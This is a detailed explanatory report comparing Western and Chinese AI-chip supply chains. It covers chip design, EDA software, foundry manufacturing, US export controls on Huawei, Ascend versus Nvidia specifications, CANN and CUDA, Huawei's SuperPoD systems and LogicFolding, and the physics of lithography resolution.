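# Western and Chinese semiconductor supply chains compared: chip design, foundry manufacturing and lithography

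## How an AI chip is made and who controls each step

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual reference point. Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend are other examples. Outside China, no single company makes such a chip from start to finish. The American company Nvidia designs the H100, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures it. Other firms supply the memory, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies the most complex machines in TSMC's factories. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics group, relies on a separate chain. That chain developed after US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, and Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026),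 an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware.

"Western supply chain" is shorthand for the linked firms of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The last three are not geographically in the West, but the chain does not work without them. Taiwan has the leading factories, South Korea makes most of the specialised memory, and Japan makes many of the wafers and factory tools. US export law groups them similarly. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that writes and enforces US export controls, treats chip designers from Taiwan the same as those from allied countries, including Japan and South Korea. The grouping is loose, since each government keeps its own export laws and many of the firms have large Chinese customers.

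### From specification to data centre

The design of an accelerator starts with targets for operations per second and memory, and a limit on power. Architects then decide how to arrange the arithmetic units, the on-chip memory and the links between them. *How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) explains that architects design each block themselves or license a ready-made one from a vendor. Electronic design automation (EDA) software translates the abstract model of the circuit into a physical layout. Before paying for any silicon, engineers simulate the circuit, check its code for errors and construct formal proofs about parts of its logic. This process takes a year or longer for a leading chip. Google's first four TPU generations went into service at intervals of 27, 15 and 15 months.

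The design depends on a particular factory from early on. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips for customers, gives the designer a "process design kit" with the information needed to design for one of its processes. A designer who loses access to a foundry therefore has to rework much of the physical layout for another foundry's kit. Each process belongs to a "node" with a name such as "7 nm". The number once roughly matched a dimension of the transistor, but it is now only a label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and one company's 7 nm need not match another's. Transistor density, the number of transistors a process can fit into a square millimetre, is more informative than the node name.

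Manufacturing begins with a wafer, a very pure and smooth disc of silicon, usually 300 mm across. Specialists use the design files to make photomasks, which work like stencils. The factory, or fab, deposits a layer of material on the wafer and coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through the mask onto the coating. The fab develops the coating, which leaves gaps in it, and etches away the material under the gaps. It then washes off the rest of the coating and starts on another layer. In between, it implants substances that alter the silicon's electrical properties, polishes the surface flat and cleans off residue. Once the transistors are complete, the fab uses similar steps to build the metal wiring above them. The process takes hundreds of steps, and the fab checks for defects along the way with inspection tools.

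A finished wafer holds many copies of the same circuit. It is cut into pieces called dies, and the share of dies that work is the yield. Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its dies work. If a wafer holds 60 dies, a yield of 80% gives 48 good ones and a yield of 40% gives 24, so each good die costs twice as much at the lower yield. Yield falls as dies get larger, and AI chips tend to have large ones. In the simplest textbook model, defects fall at random with density D, and a die of area A has no defects with probability e^(−AD). At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die of 8 cm² works about 45% of the time and one of 4 cm² about 67%. This is one reason designers sometimes divide a processor into smaller "chiplets" and join them afterwards.

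The processor die still needs memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies with vertical connections running through them, and Epoch AI calls it the most expensive component of an AI chip. Memory makers ship the stacks to TSMC, which uses its advanced packaging process, CoWoS, to place them beside the processor on a shared base that carries signals between them. An H100 package has six stacks, of which five are active in most versions. After final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages, the module goes onto a circuit board. A server typically holds four or eight modules, and the servers go into data-centre racks.

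The scarcest of these inputs limits how fast output can grow, and which input is scarcest changes over time. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*; by late 2025 it was probably HBM. The table shows Chinese firms at every step. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) and *Semiconductors*, a profile of the Chinese industry by the German research institute MERICS, describe several of these firms.

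| Step | Leading Western suppliers | Countries | Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States | Huawei, through its subsidiary HiSilicon |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | United States | Empyrean |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO; Siltronic | Japan; Germany | National Silicon Industry Group |
| Lithography machines | ASML; Nikon (older types only) | Netherlands; Japan | SMEE, Yuliangsheng (older types only) |
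| Deposition, etching and inspection tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan | Naura, AMEC |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC; Samsung; Intel | Taiwan; South Korea; United States | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States | CXMT |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC, ASE; Amkor | Taiwan; United States | JCET |
| Servers | Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro; Foxconn, Quanta | United States; Taiwan | Huawei, Inspur |

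The Chinese firms in the last column are not necessarily as good as their foreign competitors. China is a leader in conventional assembly, testing and packaging, but MERICS puts its main foundry, SMIC, roughly five years behind TSMC. That estimate is based on when each company first produced 7 nm chips. It does not measure yield or volume, and TSMC has since gone through several more rounds of innovation.

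### Measuring what a chip can do

US export rules need a number that separates a controlled chip from an ordinary one. Since 2023 that number has been total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced it after exporters complained that an earlier measure relied on the word "operations", which the industry did not define consistently. The definition is

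TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. By convention each of these counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, so 2 × MacTOPS is simply the figure in trillions of operations per second that manufacturers print on a datasheet.

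The H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the main version of the chip with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a matrix, and half as many without it. The export rule counts only the lower, "dense" figure of 1,979 trillion. TPP multiplies this figure by the bit length, which gives 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The result is the same at 16 bits, because the chip does half as many operations of twice the length. When the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. A TPP of 4,800 is enough on its own to put a data-centre chip in the most tightly controlled category, and the H100's is more than three times that.

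Analysts add up different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A chip at the 4,800 threshold counts as about 0.3 H100-equivalents.

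Both measures describe peak arithmetic speed and leave out how fast data reaches the processor, which matters a lot when a model is answering users. *AI chips*, Epoch AI's collection of its hardware data, includes an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. By that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. A comparison in H100-equivalents can therefore overstate the performance of a chip with strong arithmetic and weak memory.

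### What makes a step a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a production step with so few suppliers, and so slow to replace, that whoever controls it can deny others the final product. Officials at the US Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned similarly in 2023, writing that their controls aimed at "key gateway items" that Chinese organisations need and that China does not make. For a step to qualify, a government must also be able to enforce the denial, which is difficult if it cannot track where the product goes, even when there is only one supplier.

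Chip design is a fairly weak point of control by this standard. Several American companies design competitive accelerators and Huawei designs its own, so no single company could leave China without a design by refusing to supply one. A new generation takes a year or two to develop. Customs officers also cannot stop the transfer of a design, which consists of files and its designers' knowledge. Governments can try to withhold design software, which has far fewer suppliers, or finished chips, though these are small and numerous, which makes smuggling easier. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country.

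Manufacturing is a stronger case, though a mixed one. Nearly all leading AI chips come from TSMC, and fabs can't be smuggled. But China already has an inferior replacement in SMIC, so denying it access to TSMC reduces the quality and quantity of its chips without cutting off its supply. Enforcement can also fail because a foundry may not know who it is really making chips for. BIS responded in 2025 by requiring foundries to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry can rebut the presumption if, for instance, an approved designer vouches for the chip's performance, or if the foundry packages the chip itself outside China and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

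Control over lithography depends on the type of machine. Only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Each weighs 165 tons, and an undated MacroPolo survey of the supply chain says one costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. A government that wants to deny access to EUV has to monitor only one exporter and a small number of very large machines, so nothing else in the chain is as easy to control. Lee reported in September 2026 that China is said to have begun mass production of its own version of the older deep-ultraviolet machines, although making them reliably and with competitive yields is harder than building one.

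Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that there are so few fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers that an international agreement could track every new AI chip from the factory onwards or, in the worst case, halt production. They add that nobody today could build a covert fab for frontier chips, given its size and complexity. This is plausible as a claim about technical feasibility, but they set aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions that decide whether the Dutch, Taiwanese and American governments would all refuse the same customer at the same time.

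Using a chokepoint also affects how long the target country needs to replace the denied supply. When a commenter objected that the American controls had significantly boosted China's own materials suppliers, Bureau of Industry and Security officials conceded that the restrictions may give Chinese firms an opening to fill the gaps.

### The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

The Entity List is the US government's list of organisations that need a licence to receive goods under its export regulations. A committee from several departments adds names by majority vote and can remove them only unanimously. On 16 May 2019 it added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited an indictment that accused Huawei of violating sanctions on Iran, and it set a presumption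 of denial for licence applications. The listing hurt Huawei badly, since 33 of its 92 core suppliers were American, by MERICS's count. But it left a gap, because the regulations covered American goods anywhere in the world but foreign goods mainly when they contained more than a certain percentage of controlled American content (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). A chip that TSMC made in Taiwan to a HiSilicon design could stay below that percentage, and HiSilicon went on ordering.

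The foreign direct product rule addresses that gap because it applies according to how a product was made, whatever it contains. Under this rule the United States claims control over certain foreign goods made with American technology or equipment derived from it. On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department extended an existing version of the rule to Huawei, which it accused of "stepped-up efforts to undermine" the listing, according to WilmerHale's *Commerce Department Escalates US-China Technology Competition, Targeting Huawei Again* (2020). Greenberg Traurig's *US Commerce Department Issues New Export Restrictions Targeting Huawei* gives the central example of a foreign foundry that uses American equipment to make a chip from Huawei's design and now needs a licence to deliver it. Chips already in production could ship until 14 September. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies,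 so on 17 August the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the condition that the design be Huawei's. Under its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), suppliers needed a licence whenever Huawei was a party to the transaction or the chip would go into a Huawei product. BIS also rejected a request to exempt older technologies such as 28 nm. Since practically every advanced fab contains American equipment, the rule reached TSMC even though neither its Taiwanese factories nor their products were American. After September 2020 HiSilicon could still design advanced chips, but TSMC needed a licence from Washington to make them for it.

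## Chip design: processors, design software and programming tools

Huawei kept designing chips after it lost access to TSMC's manufacturing. He Tingbo, who heads Huawei's chip business, said in May 2026 that her team had designed and produced 381 chips in the previous six years, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026).

Chip design here includes the processor's architecture (what the chip contains), the design software (EDA) that turns the architecture into a layout, and the programming tools customers need to run their models on the chip. American companies lead in all three, but the US government can withhold some more effectively than others, and China has got much further in replacing some of them than the rest.

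### Processor architecture

An AI accelerator consists mainly of units that multiply matrices, smaller vector units for the remaining arithmetic, and the memory and wiring that supply both with data. Architects choose which number formats the chip supports. Halving the length of the numbers makes them less precise but usually lets the chip process about twice as many per second.

The best balance between computing power and memory bandwidth depends on the task. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, in a stage called prefill that needs a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer piece by piece, in a stage called decode. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every piece, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Huawei makes a version of its current Ascend 950 for each stage. Huawei's rotating chairman Xu (2025) said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD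 Interconnect* that both use the same processor die. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory for prefill, and the 950DT has faster memory for decode and training.

The specifications of the Nvidia chips and the 910C in the table below come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Those of the 950 series come from Xu and Epoch AI. The power figure for the 950PR is from TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, and is for the Atlas 350, a card with a slightly reduced version of the chip. Xu gave no power figure for the 950DT.

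| Accelerator | Year | Peak dense compute (trillion operations per second) | H100 = 1 | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 at 16 bits | 1.0 | 80 | 3.3 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 at 16 bits | 2.3 | 192 | 8.0 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2,500 at 16 bits | 2.5 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 at 16 bits | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 | 700 |
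| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 1,000 at 8 bits | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 | 600 (card) |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 1,000 at 8 bits | 0.5 | 144 | 4.0 | – |

By this measure the 950 is weaker than its predecessor. Its total processing performance, the quantity used in the US export rules, is about 8,000, compared with about 12,000 for the 910C, mainly because it contains less silicon. Epoch AI estimates that the 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each and the 950 has two of about 400 mm². It thinks Huawei shrank the dies because it now relies much more on SMIC, where too many large dies would be defective. However, the 950 supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that the 910C lacks, and it reaches 2,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, so it can still be faster for a model that works acceptably with low-precision numbers.

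Nvidia's lead over Huawei also depends on the number format. The B300 is about five times as fast as Huawei's 950 at 8 bits and nearly seven times as fast at 4 bits. Comparisons that mix formats are of little use. Huawei advertises the Atlas 350 as 2.87 times as fast as the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, but Tom's Hardware notes that the H20 has no native 4-bit mode, so nobody can verify the figure.

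Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. The 950DT has half the bandwidth of the B300, and Epoch AI finds that the two offer equal bandwidth per dollar if a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. But the Huawei price is an assumption, and The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that Huawei had raised the 950DT's price by 60%. If Epoch AI's assumption does not already include that increase, Nvidia is also ahead on bandwidth per dollar.

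Huawei plans to release a new generation of Ascend chips every year. In September 2026 it brought the release of the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026), a Russian trade report, lists 288 GB of memory, 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth and twice the computing speed of the 950. The Ascend 970, due in 2028, would reach 3,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about four-fifths of what Nvidia's B200 offered in late 2024. Nvidia's Rubin generation already has 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and Epoch AI expects the gap in peak 4-bit computing speed to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027.

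This gap reflects manufacturing at least as much as architecture. In 2022 the Chinese start-up Biren presented the BR100, which on paper performed 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 550 W. The H100 of the same year performed 989 trillion at 700 W, but had twice the memory bandwidth. Chinese architects could evidently design a competitive chip for a leading foundry's process, at least in raw arithmetic. But Biren depended on TSMC to manufacture the BR100, and export restrictions on TSMC's wafers kept it off the market.

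### Cambricon, T-Head and the move to custom chips

Huawei has the largest market share among Chinese designers, but it has several rivals. Cambricon designs AI chips and expects to supply ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. T-Head is the chip-design arm of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company. Moore Threads makes graphics processing units (GPUs), the versatile type of chip that Nvidia sells. The search company Baidu is increasing production of its own accelerators.

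*How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) describes a debate among these companies about whether China should build GPUs or application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which serve a narrower range of tasks. The large Chinese technology companies are pursuing ASICs, as Google and Amazon did in the United States with the TPU and Trainium. A designer who gives up some generality can use more of the chip's area for the arithmetic that AI models need, which is attractive when the foundry cannot offer denser transistors. Software is also less of an obstacle for a company that runs its own models on its own chips, because it has to support only those models. The risk is that models change and the chip no longer suits them.

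Additional chip designers give China some protection against a failure at Huawei. They do not automatically add computing power, because Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory. Epoch AI assumes in its forecast that Huawei's share of the main domestic supply will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

### Design software and the restrictions of 2025

A modern processor has billions of transistors, too many to place and connect by hand. Electronic design automation (EDA) software does this and predicts whether every signal will arrive on time. The prediction requires a detailed description of how the foundry's transistors behave, which the foundry supplies in its process design kit. For example, SMIC and TSMC both place neighbouring cells very close together to save space, so a transistor's electrical behaviour depends on what lies next to it. A rival to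 the American tools therefore has to be developed alongside a particular factory's manufacturing process.

Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, lead the market for electronic design automation (EDA) software, so the United States has more control over EDA than over processor architecture. In 2022 it restricted EDA tools for advanced chips but not those for mature chips. In 2025 it placed broad restrictions on software from Synopsys, Cadence and others, but withdrew these within two months under a trade agreement that also involved rare earths (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*). Manufacturers outside China need these metals for magnets and many other products, and China dominates their refining, so it could trade access to them for access to American software.

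The episode provides little evidence of how well China could manage without American EDA software, because chip design is so slow that two months of restrictions could not show up in finished products. Huawei is a better test because it remains on the Entity List, and the deal did not restore its access. While cut off from Western EDA tools, it has shipped a series of phone processors made by SMIC, from the Kirin 9000s in 2023 to the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, took apart a Kirin 9030 and found a working design made on N+3, SMIC's most advanced process. The chip has more processor cores and larger caches than its predecessor in almost the same area.

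Huawei and its partners can therefore take a complex chip from design to mass production at this level of technology. This does not prove that their software equals that of Synopsys or Cadence. A teardown reveals a chip's transistors and wires, but not how many engineers the design took, how many attempts failed, or whether Huawei still used old copies of American programs for some steps.

The chip itself also shows signs of limits. Designers usually combine compact cells with larger, faster ones, which they use where a signal would otherwise arrive late. Ahmad and Wagner found only compact cells in the Kirin 9030, and think this reflects SMIC's smaller customer base and the constraints on Chinese design software. The chip's fastest core does about as much work per clock cycle as an Arm design from 2021. The main core of Apple's M1, from 2020, does 35% more per cycle and is 57% faster overall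 at similar power. Part of that difference is due to TSMC's better process, which gave Apple more transistors to work with, so it can't all be attributed to Huawei's architects or their tools.

Other Chinese designers have had less reason to switch, because since the deal they can again buy American software for anything the 2022 rules do not cover. Huawei's success shows that a very large company can build a replacement over several years, working with a foundry that has a strong incentive to cooperate, but a start-up could not do the same.

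### CUDA and CANN

Most AI developers write their models in a framework such as PyTorch. The framework runs each operation by calling a kernel, a small program for a particular type of chip, and other libraries manage memory and data transfer between chips. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing and running kernels. Huawei's equivalent, for its Ascend chips, is CANN. A model written for Nvidia chips runs on Ascend chips only if someone has supplied a substitute for every kernel it uses, and it runs fast only if those substitutes are well optimized.

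Software can make a large difference to performance on identical hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack generated 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one program for serving models and 9,228 with another. CUDA had a head start of more than a decade on CANN, and its users have found and reported problems throughout that time. Developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other customers to help them convert their code. Huawei also sent engineers to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Even with their help, DeepSeek could not complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia.

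It is harder to say how much speed Ascend chips lose to their software. DeepSeek measured the 910C at about 60% of an H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman apply this to the H100's theoretical peak, which gives 593 trillion operations per second, or 80% of the 910C's own peak. But in the tests they cite, the H100 achieves only 700 to 750 trillion. If DeepSeek compared the two chips in actual use, the 910C reached 420 to 450 trillion, less than 60% of its peak. If the 80% figure is right, CANN would account for little lost speed in simple matrix arithmetic, where optimisation is easiest. Neither estimate covers a long training run on thousands of chips, which is where DeepSeek failed.

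The United States would gain little by banning CUDA separately from Nvidia's chips, because the software is useful mainly to people who have those chips. CUDA helps Nvidia by making customers reluctant to switch, but export controls weaken that effect in China by forcing developers to learn other software. Those developers' complaints help Huawei improve CANN, its alternative to CUDA, much as American laboratories helped Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks CANN could plausibly become competitive this way but is years behind CUDA for now.

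Huawei is trying to speed this up. Xu promised to publish most of CANN's code by the end of 2025 and to open the interfaces to the rest. Huawei also pledged 30,000 development boards and 1,500 petaflops of computing power a year to outside developers. If the petaflops figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it corresponds to about 2,000 Ascend 910Cs. The 950's hardware also makes conversion easier. Earlier Ascends applied each instruction to a whole block of data, which uses silicon efficiently but is hard to program. The 950 adds CUDA's execution model, in which many small threads each handle their own piece of data.

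Adoption so far is mostly for running models rather than training them. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% had been trained on Western hardware. In 2026 TrendForce relayed reports that DeepSeek's V4 model runs on the 910C and 950PR, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. But The Straits Times reported that, as of September 2026, the leading Chinese laboratories still trained largely on Nvidia chips. This division makes sense because a company that serves a finished model can optimise a fixed set of kernels once, whereas researchers who train new models keep changing the code.

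### Linking weaker chips into one system

Large models run on many chips at once, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Faster links reduce the time chips spend waiting for data, so a designer with weak chips can recover some performance by joining more of them with fast links. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 processors in one rack with copper cables. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which appeared in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C processors across 16 racks, 12 with 32 processors each and four with switches. Copper cannot carry such fast signals over that distance, so Huawei uses 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back.

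Patel, Nishball and Xie calculate in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025) that Huawei's system performs 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, almost twice as many as Nvidia's NVL72. It has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, but draws 4.1 times the power. It therefore uses about 2.5 times as much electricity per operation and 1.9 times as much per unit of memory bandwidth, which is the more relevant measure for decode.

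Most of the penalty comes from the processors. By the figures in the table, a B200 performs about 2.1 times as many operations per watt as a 910C. Optics and extra switches presumably account for much of the rest. At their rated power, the 384 processors alone draw about 270 kW and would use about 2.4 GWh in a year of continuous operation.

Nvidia announced a comparable optical system with 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Patel and his co-authors argue that the trade-off is different in China, where electricity is plentiful and chips are scarce. Since about 2011, China has added as much generating capacity as the whole US grid has. This explains why Huawei accepts the design's high power consumption, but the design also uses more than five times as many processors as an NVL72. Linking chips makes better use of China's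 supply but does not increase it.

Huawei calls its larger systems SuperPoDs. The Atlas 950, which Xu announced for the fourth quarter of 2026, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets. If each chip draws 600 W, like the Atlas 350 card, the processors need about 5 MW before networking and cooling. Xu claimed that the Atlas 950 has 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin system, which has 72 processor packages. By that figure, one Rubin package has the computing power of about 17 Ascends.

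The Atlas 950 also connects its chips differently from the CloudMatrix. In the CloudMatrix and in Nvidia's racks, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all of them transmit at once. Epoch AI explains that Huawei could not maintain this for the Atlas 950's 8,192 chips. Huawei instead connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups through another layer of switches. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into the network, but data for a distant chip may be delayed on links shared with other traffic. Performance therefore depends on whether the software can keep most traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements that would show whether it can.

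The systems Huawei has presented are smaller than those on its roadmap. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, reports that the Atlas 950 on show in July 2026 had 1,024 chips. Xu had announced a system of 15,488 chips for the Ascend 960, but the one Huawei launched in September 2026 has 4,096, according to 杨 (2026), in *2026华为全联接大会*. The system places its optical units right beside the processors. Huawei says that 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kW, which is over 130 W per chip.

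Customers are buying these machines. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei had deployed over 300 CloudMatrix-type systems by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that Sugon, Lenovo and almost every other large computing vendor at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 exhibited such systems.

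### Tau scaling and LogicFolding

In May 2026 He Tingbo presented a general principle behind this work, the "tau scaling law". Tau (τ) stands for the time it takes to process and move data, from the switching time of a single transistor to the delay between racks. For decades the industry has made chips faster mostly by shrinking transistors. Huawei cannot shrink them much further without extreme-ultraviolet lithography, so it proposes to reduce delays wherever it can. Other companies pursue many of the same measures under the name "system-technology co-optimisation". The "law" is a design programme and, unlike Moore's law, does not predict a rate of progress.

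Its most ambitious element is LogicFolding. Long wires are slow because both their resistance and their capacitance grow with length. For a wire of length L, with resistance r and capacitance c per unit of length, the delay is roughly

delay ≈ ½ × r × c × L².

The delay of an unbuffered wire grows with the square of its length, so halving the length cuts the delay to a quarter. Designers usually divide long wires with amplifiers called buffers, which make the delay grow only in proportion to length but take up space and power. LogicFolding instead shortens the wires by splitting a block of logic across two dies and bonding them face to face with very dense connections, so that a signal can take a short vertical hop rather than cross the block. In the ideal case, folding a square block into two equal layers halves its footprint and shortens its sides by about 29%, which halves the delay of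 an unbuffered wire along one side.

AMD and others already stack dies, but they mostly put memory or input and output circuits on a separate layer. Splitting the logic between layers is harder because the design software has to arrange both layers together and check the timing of paths that cross between them. Researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype tool for this.

The first folded chip is a Kirin phone processor from 2026. Huawei reports 54% more transistors per unit of area than in the previous generation, 41% less power and a 13% higher peak clock speed. The modest speed gain is expected, since folding shortens the wires but does not make the transistors faster. Huawei wants to raise the clock speed from 2.75 GHz to about 5 GHz by 2031. So far it has tested cores at up to 3.39 GHz in the laboratory, and their power consumption is unknown.

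Huawei also says it will match the transistor density of a "1.4 nm" process by 2031, which news reports often shortened to a promise of 1.4 nm chips. Epoch AI gives Huawei's own figure for that year, 400 million transistors per square millimetre. Ahmad and Wagner give 295 million because they convert Huawei's numbers to a standard measure, which averages the density of two common types of circuit with weights of 60% and 40%. The two figures agree after conversion. Huawei counts 155 million for its unfolded chip of 2025, where the standard measure gives 114 million, and applying the same ratio to 400 million gives about 294 million.

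The larger problem is that Huawei counts the transistors in all layers and divides them by the area of one. This is a legitimate way to describe a package, but TSMC's process densities refer to a single layer. Ahmad and Wagner applied Huawei's method to AMD's MI450X, a 2026 accelerator with one TSMC die on top of another, and obtained 460 million transistors per square millimetre, more than 50% above Huawei's target for 2031. This figure is theoretical and assumes that both dies reach the full logic density of their processes, so the real chip will have fewer transistors. Even so, we can learn little about who is ahead by comparing stacked Huawei chips with unstacked TSMC ones.

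Huawei's 2031 target, a density of 295 million on the standard measure, is conceivable with older lithography, but it depends on a manufacturing process that SMIC has not demonstrated. Two complete layers of SMIC's current process would give 228 million. That is enough for the roadmap's 215 million in 2030 if Huawei folds nearly the whole chip. Reaching 295 million would require a third layer, a denser SMIC process or some use of extreme-ultraviolet machines. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC could reach about 164 million per layer two generations from now by moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, at high cost. Two such layers would be enough to meet the target. The result would match a 1.4 nm process only in density, while its power efficiency, yield and cost would still be those of a much older generation.

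Huawei plans to fold three more generations of phone chips before its first folded Ascend AI chip, the 990, in 2030. An Ascend uses several hundred watts, compared with perhaps 10 W for a phone processor, and heat from the inner layer is hard to remove. Larger dies are also more likely to be defective. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies will at the same defect density. If a factory bonds whole wafers without first removing the bad dies, both layers work in about half of the phone stacks and 1–2% of the large ones. Huawei could use smaller dies, as it did in the 950, but it would lose some of the density it gained. Nvidia reportedly intends to stack dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process in its Feynman generation, which it expects to ship in 2028, two years before the first folded Ascend.

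## Lithography machines and why one company supplies the most advanced

Huawei is folding its chips because SMIC's lithography machines cannot print much finer transistors. The wavelength of a machine's light and the quality of its optics limit how small a pattern it can print. Only ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes machines that can print the finest patterns.

### How a scanner prints

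A lithography machine works like a slide projector that shrinks the picture. Optics behind the mask reduce the image, by a factor of four in most machines, and focus it on the wafer's light-sensitive coating, called resist. The resist becomes soluble (or, in some types, insoluble) where light hits it. As ASML's *Lithography principles* explains, the machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy.

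Engineers call the advanced machines scanners because they light only a narrow strip of the mask at a time. The mask and the wafer move past the strip in opposite directions, the mask four times as fast, until the whole pattern is on the wafer. One scan covers a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, which limits a die to 858 mm². About 60 complete fields fit on a 300 mm wafer. For each later layer, the wafer stage has to bring every field back to the same place to within a few nanometres.

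The lens system in ASML's best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines is more than 1.2 m tall and weighs over a tonne, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. The light pulses warm it by thousandths of a degree, which distorts the image by nanometres. That is enough to spoil a chip, so thousands of actuators constantly adjust the lenses' positions.

### The resolution formula

The Rayleigh criterion gives the finest pattern that one exposure can print:

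half-pitch = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

For a set of parallel lines, the pitch is the distance from one line to the next, and the half-pitch is roughly the width of a line. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. It equals n × sin θ, where θ is the angle of the outermost ray and n is the refractive index of the medium between the optics and the wafer. k₁ covers the rest of the process, including the resist, the mask design and the angle of illumination. ASML gives 0.25 as the physical lower limit of k₁.

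That limit follows from diffraction. A mask whose lines have pitch p, measured at the wafer, splits the light into separate beams, and n × sin θ differs by λ ÷ p between neighbouring beams. The optics must collect at least two beams, because a single beam lights the wafer evenly and carries no pattern. They accept values of n × sin θ from −NA to +NA, so λ ÷ p can be at most 2 × NA, and half the pitch must therefore be at least 0.25 × λ ÷ NA.

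Near the limit, the image has little contrast and small errors ruin it, so fabs stay somewhat above the limit. They can get closer by carefully choosing the angle of the light and by altering the shapes on the mask so that the intended pattern prints on the wafer. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes the second technique, called optical proximity correction.

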